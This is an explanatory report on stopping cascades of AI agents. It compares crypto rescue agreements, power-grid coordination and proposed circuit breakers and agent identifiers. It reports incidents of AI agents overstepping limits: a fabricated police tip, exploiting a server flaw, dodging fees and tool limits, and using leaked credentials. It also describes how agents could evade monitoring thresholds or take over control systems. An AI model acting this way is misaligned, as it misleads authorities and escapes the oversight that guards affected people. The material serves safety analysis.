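This conflict is especially sharp in cryptocurrency, where thieves can empty a project's accounts in minutes and nobody can reverse the transfers. In August 2022, a flaw in Nomad, a service that moved tokens between blockchains, let anyone copy a thief's successful transaction and substitute their own address. People using hundreds of addresses did so, and Nomad lost about $190 million. Well-meaning outsiders could also copy the transaction to keep the money safe, but during the attack they looked exactly like the thieves. Nomad did not publish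 an address for returning the money, or promise a reward, until after the attack.

The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit founded by security researchers, runs an emergency contact service called SEAL 911. Anyone who discovers an attack can write to a Telegram bot, which forwards the message to vetted volunteers. A volunteer replies, checks what is happening and brings in people who know the affected project.

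By adopting SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement, a crypto project gives outsiders advance permission to rescue money during an attack. The project publishes which accounts the agreement covers, where rescued money should go and how large a reward it will pay. If an attack has already begun, an outsider may use the same flaw to take the remaining money before the thief does, and must send it to the published address within 72 hours. In return, the project agrees not to sue.

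Suppose an attack drains $1 million a minute. A volunteer is ready to start a rescue after five minutes, but finding someone at the project who can approve it takes another 30. That delay costs $30 million. Safe Harbor removes the delay, which a hotline could not do if the person in charge were asleep.

The agreement binds only the project that adopted it, so it can't stop a prosecutor or an unrelated customer from taking action against the rescuer. It doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet. It also relies on outsiders to judge correctly whether an attack is real, and they could lose the money if they handle the rescue badly.

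#### What others could permit in advance

Permission is easier to give when the action can do little harm. For example, GitHub lets anyone who finds one of its access tokens exposed online submit it for revocation without logging in. An abuser would already need the token, and could do far more harm by using it than by revoking it. The main risk is an outage in systems that depend on the token. GitHub also retired npm's old credentials slowly to avoid such outages.

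A service like this could have helped in several of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents used credentials that people had accidentally left in public places, including the 14 for Hugging Face. Through such a service, anyone who noticed them could have cancelled them in seconds without finding out whose they were.

Victims of an AI agent can block it from their own servers without permission, but they need the operator's permission to do anything on the operator's side, such as pausing a test. No AI company is known to have given outsiders this power, and companies have good reason to hesitate, since a competitor or a prankster could use it to interrupt legitimate work. A company could instead promise that its own staff will pause a run whenever an outsider sends plausible evidence, and investigate afterward. Without such a promise, the staff who take the call might decide, as OpenAI's on-call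 staff did on June 27, that the run does not need to stop.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, the day Claude Mythos 5 published mlflow-ui on PyPI, a smaller Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. No human at Anthropic knew about the tip for more than two months.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.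 It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator. An ordinary filter on the receiving side stopped the cascade at its first step, before the tip could waste detectives' time or point them toward an innocent person. As a result, no one at the police department had any reason to complain, and they could not have learned from an anonymous form whom to complain to.

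Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days. It informed the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on October 8, according to a note in Anthropic's report. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable." Nearly all of that delay came before the discovery, so a direct line to the police could have saved at most nine or ten days.

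#### Why it took so long

Anthropic found the tip in the same review of test records that had uncovered the PyPI incident in July. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company first examined cybersecurity tests, then other tests in which Claude could reach the internet, looking for incidents as serious as the earlier ones. It found none and only then searched for less serious behavior. This order makes sense when there are millions of records to read, but it makes the people affected by minor incidents wait longest.

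Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts the cases into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on Claude's web-reading tool. In the most intrusive example, a model that could not reach a university's scientific tool found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Another model got data from a state agency without paying its fee.

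Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The operator of one link-shortening service had contacted Anthropic on its own initiative, which shows that an affected outsider can sometimes trace an agent's activity to the right company.

Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the July incidents, which fits the cases it describes. But as Rijo points out, the report omits how many incidents there were and how many records were searched, so outsiders can't tell how common such actions are. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it shows the need for independent verification.

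Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions. When Anthropic tested the new tools, they blocked every case in the report, though the company already knew about those cases. Cutting off access protects other organizations even if Anthropic doesn't know which ones are at risk or how to reach them.

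### Would the new reporting rules arrive in time?

Governments have begun to require or encourage AI companies to report incidents. Under these rules, the reports go mostly to officials or other AI companies, and an affected organization may never receive them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so its rule would not cover a false tip or most of the other incidents of 2026.

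Even if the two deadlines applied to all of these incidents, and the operator had to tell the affected organization as well as the state, they would still run from the day the operator finds out.

| Incident (2026) | Agents' activity ended | Operator found out | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | June 22, with a brief return on July 1 and 2 | Probably by June 21 | June 24 | July 6 | Not by September 9 |
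| mlflow-ui | July 18 or soon after | July 24 | July 27 | August 8 | Notices sent July 27 |
| Hugging Face | July 13 | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 | July 20 |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 1 | October 13 | October 7 or 8 |

Neither deadline would have stopped the main activity in any of these cases. In three of them, it was over before the operator found out, and on DseWiki it ended a day afterward. Under the 72-hour rule, DseWiki's moderator would have had a week to lock the wiki before the agents briefly returned, and the Philadelphia notice would have come about a week earlier. The 15-day rule would have changed only the DseWiki case. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact when OpenAI realized what had happened, so neither deadline would have changed that case.

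The same deadlines look even longer beside an automated cascade. If each round takes a minute, 4,320 rounds fit into 72 hours.

A late notice can still prevent further harm when an agent has obtained credentials, as in the mlflow-ui case, or left a program running, as at Hugging Face. In these cases, a three-day deadline is better than a fifteen-day one.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), but the call sets no deadline. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Shared alerts could help AI companies because one company's agents may behave as another's did a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, for example, unintentionally prompted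 Anthropic to search its own records. But an alert among the signatories would not reach a police department or a volunteer who runs a wiki unless somebody passed it on.

#### Sending the first message sooner

An operator can tell an affected organization about an incident long before it understands the cause. Anthropic wrote that it informed the Philadelphia police as soon as its technical review was complete. Investigators need detailed records for such a review. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep an agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about its tools so that investigators can find out why something went wrong.

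A first warning only has to tell the recipient roughly when the agent acted, which account or address it used, what it touched and whom to call back. Some proposals suggest putting contact details in an agent's identifier, which would also let the recipient make the first call. In the Philadelphia case, the operator already had the date, the name of the website and the text of the tip on September 28, which would have been enough for the police to find the tip in their records that day.

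## Power grids: automatic disconnection and a coordinator who can give orders

A warning lets the recipient decide what to do. In North America, reliability coordinators monitor the power grid across many companies' territories. A coordinator can order a power company to cut off some of its customers, and the company has to obey. Coordinators did not clearly have this power on August 14, 2003, when power companies phoned one another for almost an hour and a half while lines failed across Ohio.

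### How one failed line overloads others

Electricity flows along every available path at once, and power companies generally can't choose which line it takes. When a line fails, its share immediately moves to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines each bring 600 megawatts (MW) to a city and can each safely carry 800. If one fails, the other two have to carry 900 each. If one of those fails too, the last line has to carry all 1,800.

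Cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding, can stop this. The company has to shed 200 MW after the first failure to bring the two remaining lines back to their limit, and 1,000 MW if it waits until after the second. In the branching model used earlier, every action had the same chance of setting off another, but on a grid each failure makes the next one more likely.

Grid operators therefore follow a rule called N-1, under which the grid must always be able to lose its most important line or power plant without overloading the rest. After a failure, they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one, usually by changing how much each power plant produces.

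Each company also protects its own equipment with relays, devices that automatically disconnect a line or generator when a reading passes a set limit. The usual relay on a power line measures voltage and current at its own end of the line. Short circuits and severe overloads both cause low voltage and high current, so a relay can disconnect an undamaged line when its capacity is most needed.

### An hour and a half of phone calls

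The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs that afternoon from equipment records and recorded calls. At 2:14 p.m. Eastern time, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. The company's computer staff received automatic pages about failed servers, restarted one and thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

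FirstEnergy then lost three major lines, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. All three had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency limit. The N-1 rule prepares a grid for one failure at a time, but these lines shared a weakness. AI agents built on similar models may also share weaknesses.

Three other organizations had part of the picture: the neighboring power company AEP, AEP's reliability coordinator PJM, and FirstEnergy's coordinator MISO.

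| Time (p.m.) | Call | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | AEP asks FirstEnergy about a brief failure of a line they share | FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 3:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from its own equipment | FirstEnergy still sees no problem, and AEP decides its reading may be a fluke |
| 3:35 | AEP asks PJM to help reduce the load on the shared line | Neither knows that another line failed three minutes earlier |
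| 3:36 | MISO warns FirstEnergy what would happen if that other line failed | It has already failed |
| 3:46 | A nuclear plant calls FirstEnergy for the third time, to say it is close to shutting down | FirstEnergy never declares an emergency |
| 3:56 | PJM tells FirstEnergy that a fourth line, Sammis-Star, is dangerously overloaded | FirstEnergy can't confirm this and blames AEP |

These calls reached people with the authority to act, as the network operators' hotline was meant to do. But the callers often had outdated information, and FirstEnergy trusted the absence of alarms on its own system over what its neighbors told it. Its operators also rarely told one another what they had heard. FirstEnergy's emergency limit for the Sammis-Star line was 22% higher than the one AEP and both coordinators used, so the same reading could be an emergency for those three organizations but acceptable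 to FirstEnergy.

MISO should have had the widest view of the grid, but its computer model had stopped producing usable results because it lacked data on a failed line in another company's area. MISO could not see FirstEnergy's full situation in the model until 4:04. The Sammis-Star line disconnected less than two minutes later, at 4:05:57.

For the next three minutes, the grid settled after each new failure. Then lines and power plants began disconnecting much faster, and by 4:13 more than 508 generators at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

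#### How much load, and by when

The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW the blackout eventually affected. In their model, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 3:41 would have been enough to save Sammis-Star. Waiting 25 minutes therefore increased the amount FirstEnergy needed to shed by at least 500 MW.

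FirstEnergy did not try to shed any load before Sammis-Star failed. It could disconnect only a few groups of customers remotely and would have had to send staff out to switch off others. Even if its operators had understood the situation at 3:45, it might not have been able to shed 1,500 MW in time. It also had no equipment in the area that would shed load automatically when voltage fell. The investigators thought such equipment might have prevented the blackout, and it would have operated even if nobody in the control room knew what was wrong.

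### Relays that spread the blackout and relays that contained it

A backup relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line even though the line had no short circuit. The relay was set to detect faults well beyond the end of its own line, and it reacted to the heavy load as if it were a distant fault. In under five minutes, similar relays disconnected another 13 important lines.

Without those relays, the investigators think, each overloaded line might have lasted up to 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something and failing. One smaller line had already lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal limit. Even 15 minutes in this state might have given people time to notice the problem and shed load. The relays made the blackout much larger and faster by disconnecting individual lines to prevent damage that was still minutes away, though they did not start the blackout.

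Many power plants also disconnected too early. A grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, falls when customers use more power than the plants produce. In much of the Northeast, automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to reduce demand, began at 59.3 cycles. Operators were supposed to set generators to stay connected until load shedding had gone through several steps. Some generators were set to disconnect sooner, which worsened the shortage that load shedding was meant to correct. Trading firms did something similar in the 2010 flash crash, when their automatic pauses removed most of the buyers.

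Automatic load shedding across the region cut off about 25,000 MW, roughly 17 times what would have been enough in Ohio before 4:05:57. It could not keep the power on in New York City, where the shortage was too large and the grid too unstable. New England needed to shed only about 1,100 MW because its power plants produced nearly enough for its own customers. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power.

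Separation did more to limit the blackout. Within about six seconds, without anyone giving an order, relays disconnected the lines that linked New York to Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which cut the failing northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid. Areas to the south and west kept power with almost no disturbance.

But the boundary was largely an accident of geography, since long lines with few alternatives nearby tend to disconnect first. The investigators also concluded that equipment designed to split the grid at chosen places would not have helped that day. For AI agents, this suggests only that a cut between organizations can protect everyone on the far side, while the side that has lost its supplies may fail faster.

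Québec avoided most of the trouble because it was connected to its neighbors mainly through direct-current links, which carry power but largely block sudden swings in frequency. The drawback is that these links don't provide instant help when a power plant fails. The towel supplier could create a similar buffer by sending its orders to the mill once a day instead of immediately. It would restock more slowly, but the hotel manager would usually have time to cancel.

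### Who can give orders

In 2003, North America already had 18 reliability coordinators and a set of grid rules written by NERC, an industry body. NERC identified seven violations by FirstEnergy and the two coordinators, but it could not penalize anyone because compliance was voluntary.

MISO's authority was also unclear. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the necessary authority over it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force nevertheless concluded that MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to make its grid safe. The task force recommended clearer authority for coordinators and, above all, mandatory standards.

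In 2005, Congress passed a law that made such standards possible, and they became enforceable in the United States in 2007. NERC writes them and a federal regulator approves them. Under these standards, a reliability coordinator can order power companies in its area to change a plant's output, reconnect or disconnect a line, or shed load. A company must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. If it can't comply, it has to tell the coordinator.

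When a coordinator gives an order by telephone, the recipient repeats it and the coordinator confirms or corrects it. Control rooms keep recordings and logs, which auditors can use to check whether the company obeyed the order. The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the limit has since risen with inflation. Florida Power & Light, for example, agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

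The coordinator normally can't disconnect customers itself. The company's staff or equipment has to do it, so the order takes effect only as fast as the company can carry it out. In 2003, clear authority to give orders would not have been enough for MISO. It needed working data at least as much, because it did not understand the situation until two minutes before it was too late.

The investigators also recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation. An operator who cuts off 100,000 homes to prevent a blackout can never prove that the blackout would have happened. An on-call engineer who pauses an expensive AI test on incomplete evidence is in a similar position and may need similar protection.

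### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

In 2003, people had an hour between the first major line failure and the point where it was too late. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade that took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

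| Time (p.m., local) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Power plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

High voltage was the cause this time. Power plants can help hold voltage down, but each also disconnects itself if the voltage gets too high. When the first plants disconnected, the voltage rose, which made more plants disconnect and raised the voltage further. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

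Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not stop a cascade of this kind, because it is designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage. An off switch designed for one type of failure may not stop another type and can make it worse.

#### Could a coordinator have acted?

Nobody could have stopped the cascade by telephone after 12:32:57. The blackout would have crossed the border between Spain and Portugal and become complete in the time it takes to give an order and hear it repeated back.

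There was more time beforehand, as voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30. From 12:03, power on the grid swung back and forth in two strong oscillations, and the French and Spanish operators responded under a protocol they had already agreed on. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, emphasizes that this coordinated response resolved the oscillations. It has an interest in saying so, but ENTSO-E also found that the measures worked.

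The measures also contributed to the next problem by reducing the load on lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, coils that lower voltage, because voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time.

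A coordinator could have ordered more reactors back on a few minutes earlier, but only if it had known that plants were about to disconnect while voltage was still within limits. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, only slightly below the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. Correct protection settings and automatic voltage control would have been a better defense than a faster order, and Europe could have required them months in advance.

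Authority over the grid is also more divided in Europe than in North America. National operators run their own grids in real time, while regional centers help them coordinate. The centers are also legally required to investigate blackouts of this size, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. Another coordinator would have added little during those 24 seconds. But separation worked again. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance beyond a small area of southwest France.

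### What a coordinator for AI agents would need

A grid coordinator knows which companies operate in its area and has a phone number for each. Operators of large plants have to identify themselves before they connect to the grid. Nobody can coordinate the agents on public websites this way, because an agent can start posting on an old wiki without its operator or the wiki's owner knowing.

Even on the grid, this advantage is shrinking. ENTSO-E found that many small generators in Spain, such as household solar panels, also disconnected as voltage rose, but it had to estimate how many, partly from one equipment maker's data. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, recommends finding out what small generators are doing and making sure everything connected to the grid follows its rules. A registry of AI companies would have a similar gap if it left out the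 thousands of people who run agents on their own computers.

The grid's other great advantage is that its frequency is almost the same everywhere in normal operation and falls whenever power runs short. A relay in one substation can therefore help correct a shortage hundreds of miles away without anyone making a phone call or identifying the cause. AI agents have no shared measure like frequency, or like the stock index that triggers trading halts. In Spain, frequency fell only after the cascade was well under way, which shows the risk of relying on a single measure.

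Power companies also accept that stopping a cascade means cutting off customers who did nothing wrong. They decide in advance which groups to disconnect, so nobody has to negotiate during an emergency. AI companies could agree on which agents to pause first, starting with tests and low-priority work. But no coordinator has standing authority to make one AI company pause harmless agents because another company's systems are failing, and the voluntary contact schemes between network operators don't require companies to do so.

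Such a pause would also need a restart plan. Most power plants need outside electricity to start, so grid operators keep some that can start alone, use them to power small areas, and then join those areas together. Digital Substation, a trade publication, calls for mandatory tests of these self-starting plants at least every three years. Operators plan the order of restoration and train for it. Portugal restored its grid in about 12 hours and Spain in 16. Amazon's engineers had no established recovery procedure when their server leases expired in October 2025. A coordinator that paused thousands of agents would have to decide which systems to reconnect first and how to check that a restarted agent would not pick up its old instructions from a public page.

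## Proposals for halting, identifying and recalling AI agents

AI agents have no equivalent of a power grid's reliability coordinator, but researchers have proposed many of the tools one would need. These include circuit breakers that slow or pause agents, identifiers that show who runs them, and ways to revoke an agent's access and cancel its actions. Payment companies already use one form of agent identification, but much of the rest exists only as a design.

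### A circuit breaker with several steps

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), contains the most detailed proposal for a graded halt. The paper addresses the concern that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a large network of specialized agents instead of in a single model. It proposes that such agents trade with one another in a specially designed market with a circuit breaker.

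The breaker would monitor several signs of trouble at once, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. At first it would limit requests or charge more per transaction only for the fastest agents or in one part of the market. If that were not enough, it could pause all non-essential activity in the market.

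A fee of one cent per request would cost $2 a day for an ordinary agent that sends 200 requests, and $10,000 a day for one that sends a million. This should discourage an operator that is watching its costs. But a malfunctioning agent may keep paying until its budget runs out, so a rate limit is safer for accidents.

After a halt, the market could return to full operation only once people had analyzed what happened, classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This rule is stricter than the stock market's 15-minute halt and might have kept OpenAI from restarting its tests in July 2026 while a route to the internet was still open. But a halt with no clear cause could go on indefinitely.

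Tomašev and colleagues don't give numerical thresholds and did not test the breaker. They call for prototypes, starting with narrow and easily controlled uses.

#### False alarms

Suppose the market has 1,000 sections and the breaker checks each one once a minute, which is 1.44 million checks a day. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 14 false alarms a day. Fourteen short rate limits on single sections would be a nuisance, but 14 general pauses would make the market useless. The steps therefore handle false alarms well, as long as the general pause requires much stronger evidence than a rate limit does.

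Going through the steps takes time, though, and a fast cascade may spread before they are complete. A general pause also harms services that depend on the paused agents, so the proposal exempts essential activity. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as essential, as power companies do with their customers, and every operator has a reason to want its own agents included.

#### Agents that learn to avoid the trigger

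An agent can avoid triggering a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They recommend changing, undisclosed triggers, much as a company doesn't know what its auditors will check. Hidden triggers should also weaken the magnet effect, since participants can't rush to act before a threshold they don't know.

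Agents would soon discover a hidden threshold that never changes. If it lies between 0 and 1,024 requests a minute, an agent can find it in ten tries by halving the range each time. Changing the threshold makes those results outdated. Even a threshold that agents have discovered works as a rate limit, because an agent has to slow down to avoid tripping the breaker.

Splitting the activity among many agents is harder to prevent. As with rate limits, the breaker has to add up the requests of all agents with the same operator, which requires knowing who runs each one. Tomašev and colleagues would make this possible in their proposed market by requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to register an identifier tied to its legal owner before entering.

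#### The enclosed market

The whole design assumes a market separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check payments, messages and code before these took effect outside the market.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the market's purpose, because the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world. They also doubt that human checks could keep up. If 1,000 agents each propose one outside action every ten minutes, that makes 6,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so the market would need 200 reviewers at all times.

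Keeping the market closed would also be difficult. In 2026, agents got out of tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A market with agents from thousands of companies would have far more ways out to block.

### Who can apply which controls

Agents that deal with one another outside an enclosed market need controls that existing organizations can apply. Reid and colleagues sort these controls by who would have to act. The last column of the table shows what remains in an open environment, where no common authority governs the agents.

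| Who acts | Control | In an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator | Limits on an agent's rate of actions, total use of resources and use of tools | Still available |
| Each operator | Human approval of large or irreversible commitments | Still available |
| Organizations that share an agreement | Mandatory incident reports and a joint response plan | Voluntary reports only |
| Whoever runs the shared platform | Delays and clearance periods | Only on platforms that choose to have them |
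| Whoever runs the shared platform | Monitoring of all agents together, with undisclosed triggers for slowing or pausing them | Missing |
| Several platforms together | Halts and reversals that cover all of them | Missing |

The entry on delays is inferred from the lack of a common platform. Reid and colleagues themselves identify the lack of monitoring and of joint halts as open problems.

#### Delays and clearance periods

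A mandatory delay makes an agent wait between deciding on an action and taking it. A clearance period gives either side time to cancel a deal after two agents have agreed to it and before it becomes final. Both measures help only if someone is watching during the wait, and they slow down every legitimate transaction.

In a chain of firms, a clearance period works only if the later firms wait too. Suppose the hotel chain from the towel example has an hour to cancel its order, but the supplier reorders from the mill immediately. Even if the hotel chain cancels in time, the mill may go on weaving the towels. If the supplier waits until the hour is over, the mill won't start on a cancelled order, but five firms each waiting an hour in turn would add five hours. A quicker solution is to run all the clearance periods at once and pass any cancellation down the chain.

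To do that, each firm needs to know which of its orders came from the cancelled one. Reid and colleagues describe a technique called taint tracing, in which software tags each instruction or piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag through every later step. They propose it for finding the source of a malicious instruction, but the supplier could use the same tags to find which order to cancel at the mill. The companies would need a common format so that the tags stay readable when they pass from one company's software to another's.

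#### Joint plans

Incident reports help when a failure that starts at one firm shows up at another. Reid and colleagues want agreements to make these reports mandatory, because a firm that sees only its own part might otherwise have to discover the same problem on its own. They also propose that participants agree in advance on how to respond together to a data leak. A similar plan for runaway agents could list the people to call and the systems each firm will pause.

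Without such an agreement, even willing companies could have trouble acting together. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered a halt and interrupted other companies' business.

### Giving one party the job of stopping

When several parties can each see part of a problem, each may leave it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens among AI agents and what prevents it.

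In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

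Either a single agent worked on the whole program, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

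Based on the transcripts, the gap seemed to arise because teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the average gap across the models fell from 24 points to 4.

Teams did best when one coding agent was named safety lead, with permission to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. Across the models, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Naming a safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, but less consistently across models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work. A group chat helped only some models.

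Results were similar but weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task does not reliably predict how it will behave in a team on another. Teams running on Opus 4.6 with both a lead and a document were also about 8 points behind a single agent.

All of these agents belonged to one team and ran in the same software, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could stop a cascade. But the study gives a reason to doubt plans that only alert every participant. In 2003, several power companies and coordinators knew that something was wrong in Ohio, but none acted in time. A joint response plan should probably name one organization to take charge and give it the authority to do so. The safety lead could edit every file, but the organization in charge of a joint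 response could pause other companies' agents only if those companies had agreed beforehand.

#### Too much power in one place

Whoever can pause everyone's agents can also misuse that power. A company could halt a competitor's agents during its busiest week, or a government could stop agents that distribute news. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents, might take over the central systems and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They want several independent bodies to have authority to investigate and intervene, but leave open how to prevent those bodies from abusing it.

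Power grids have a partial safeguard against false or malicious orders, since a coordinator's orders are recorded and auditors can examine them afterward. The power to pause agents could also be much weaker than the power to shut them down. For example, one body might order a 30-minute pause that would end automatically unless a second body extended it. A false or malicious order would then halt agents for only half an hour. The second body would have to be on call at all times, or a pause could end before a real emergency did.

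### What an agent's identifier would contain

A coordinator can't pause an agent, or call its operator, without knowing which agent it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running copy of an AI system, called an instance. Each chat session counts as a separate instance, because one copy can malfunction or fall victim to an attack while others work normally.

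The identifier itself could be as simple as a code for the system followed by a number for the instance. It would come with a record, or a link to one, which might contain:

- the company that runs the agent, so that others know whom to notify
- technical documentation and known incidents
- the identifiers of the agent that created it and of any agents it has created
- certificates about the agent, for example which tools it can use

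The example of certifying an agent's tools comes from a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which also suggests certifying how independently an agent may act. A supplier could use such a certificate to check whether a purchasing agent may place an order without a person's approval.

The record does not have to name the person using the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and reveal it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But if many sites record the same identifier, they could use it to track someone's agent across the web. In 2024, Chan and colleagues therefore recommended limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people.

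#### How a site would check it

Someone could cheat by altering a record on its way to the site, making up a record in another company's name, or attaching a genuine record to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration. The company that issues the record can prevent forgery by adding a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

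It is harder to rule out that a genuine record has been attached to the wrong agent. Each request needs its own signature to show that it came from the agent the record describes. If agents can read the secret key used for signing, they can share it, as OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face credentials they found. The operator should keep the key in separate software that signs requests as they leave the operator's network.

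Even a perfect signature proves only who made a claim, not that the claim is true. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

#### What exists now

Operators can already sign their agents' web requests with a method called Web Bot Auth. Reid and colleagues recommend that they do so even on sites that do not require it, though those sites may never check the signature.

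Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, already lets the shop and both banks involved recognize that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar systems around the same time.

Common protocols for agents are also spreading, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which standardize how agents communicate and find skills and tools they lack. These protocols make it easier for different companies' agents to work together, and therefore for a mistake to spread between them. Identity systems are developing more slowly. Reid and colleagues warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible identity standards, and that no institution has taken on the job of connecting them.

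#### How revocation would reach a site

Cancelling an agent's identifier has no effect at a site that has already accepted it and never checks it again. The site could ask the issuer before every important action whether the identifier is still valid. Cancellation would then take effect quickly, but the issuer would learn which sites the agent uses, and the site would have to decide what to do when the issuer does not answer.

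Alternatively, the issuer could notify every site that has accepted the agent, but in an open environment it usually has no list of those sites. Reid and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to broadcast a revocation in such an environment. Current decentralized systems use credentials that expire quickly and need frequent renewal, so the issuer can revoke one by no longer renewing it. This is awkward for agents that run for weeks, and a fault at the issuer would lock out all of its agents at once.

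### A wrong order at 200 firms

Suppose a restaurant chain uses an agent to buy vegetables from 200 local suppliers. The agent has created ten helper agents, each dealing with 20 of them. At 9:00 one morning, a mix-up between kilograms and crates makes the helpers order far too much from every supplier. They also fail to record the confirmations, so they will resend the orders every hour.

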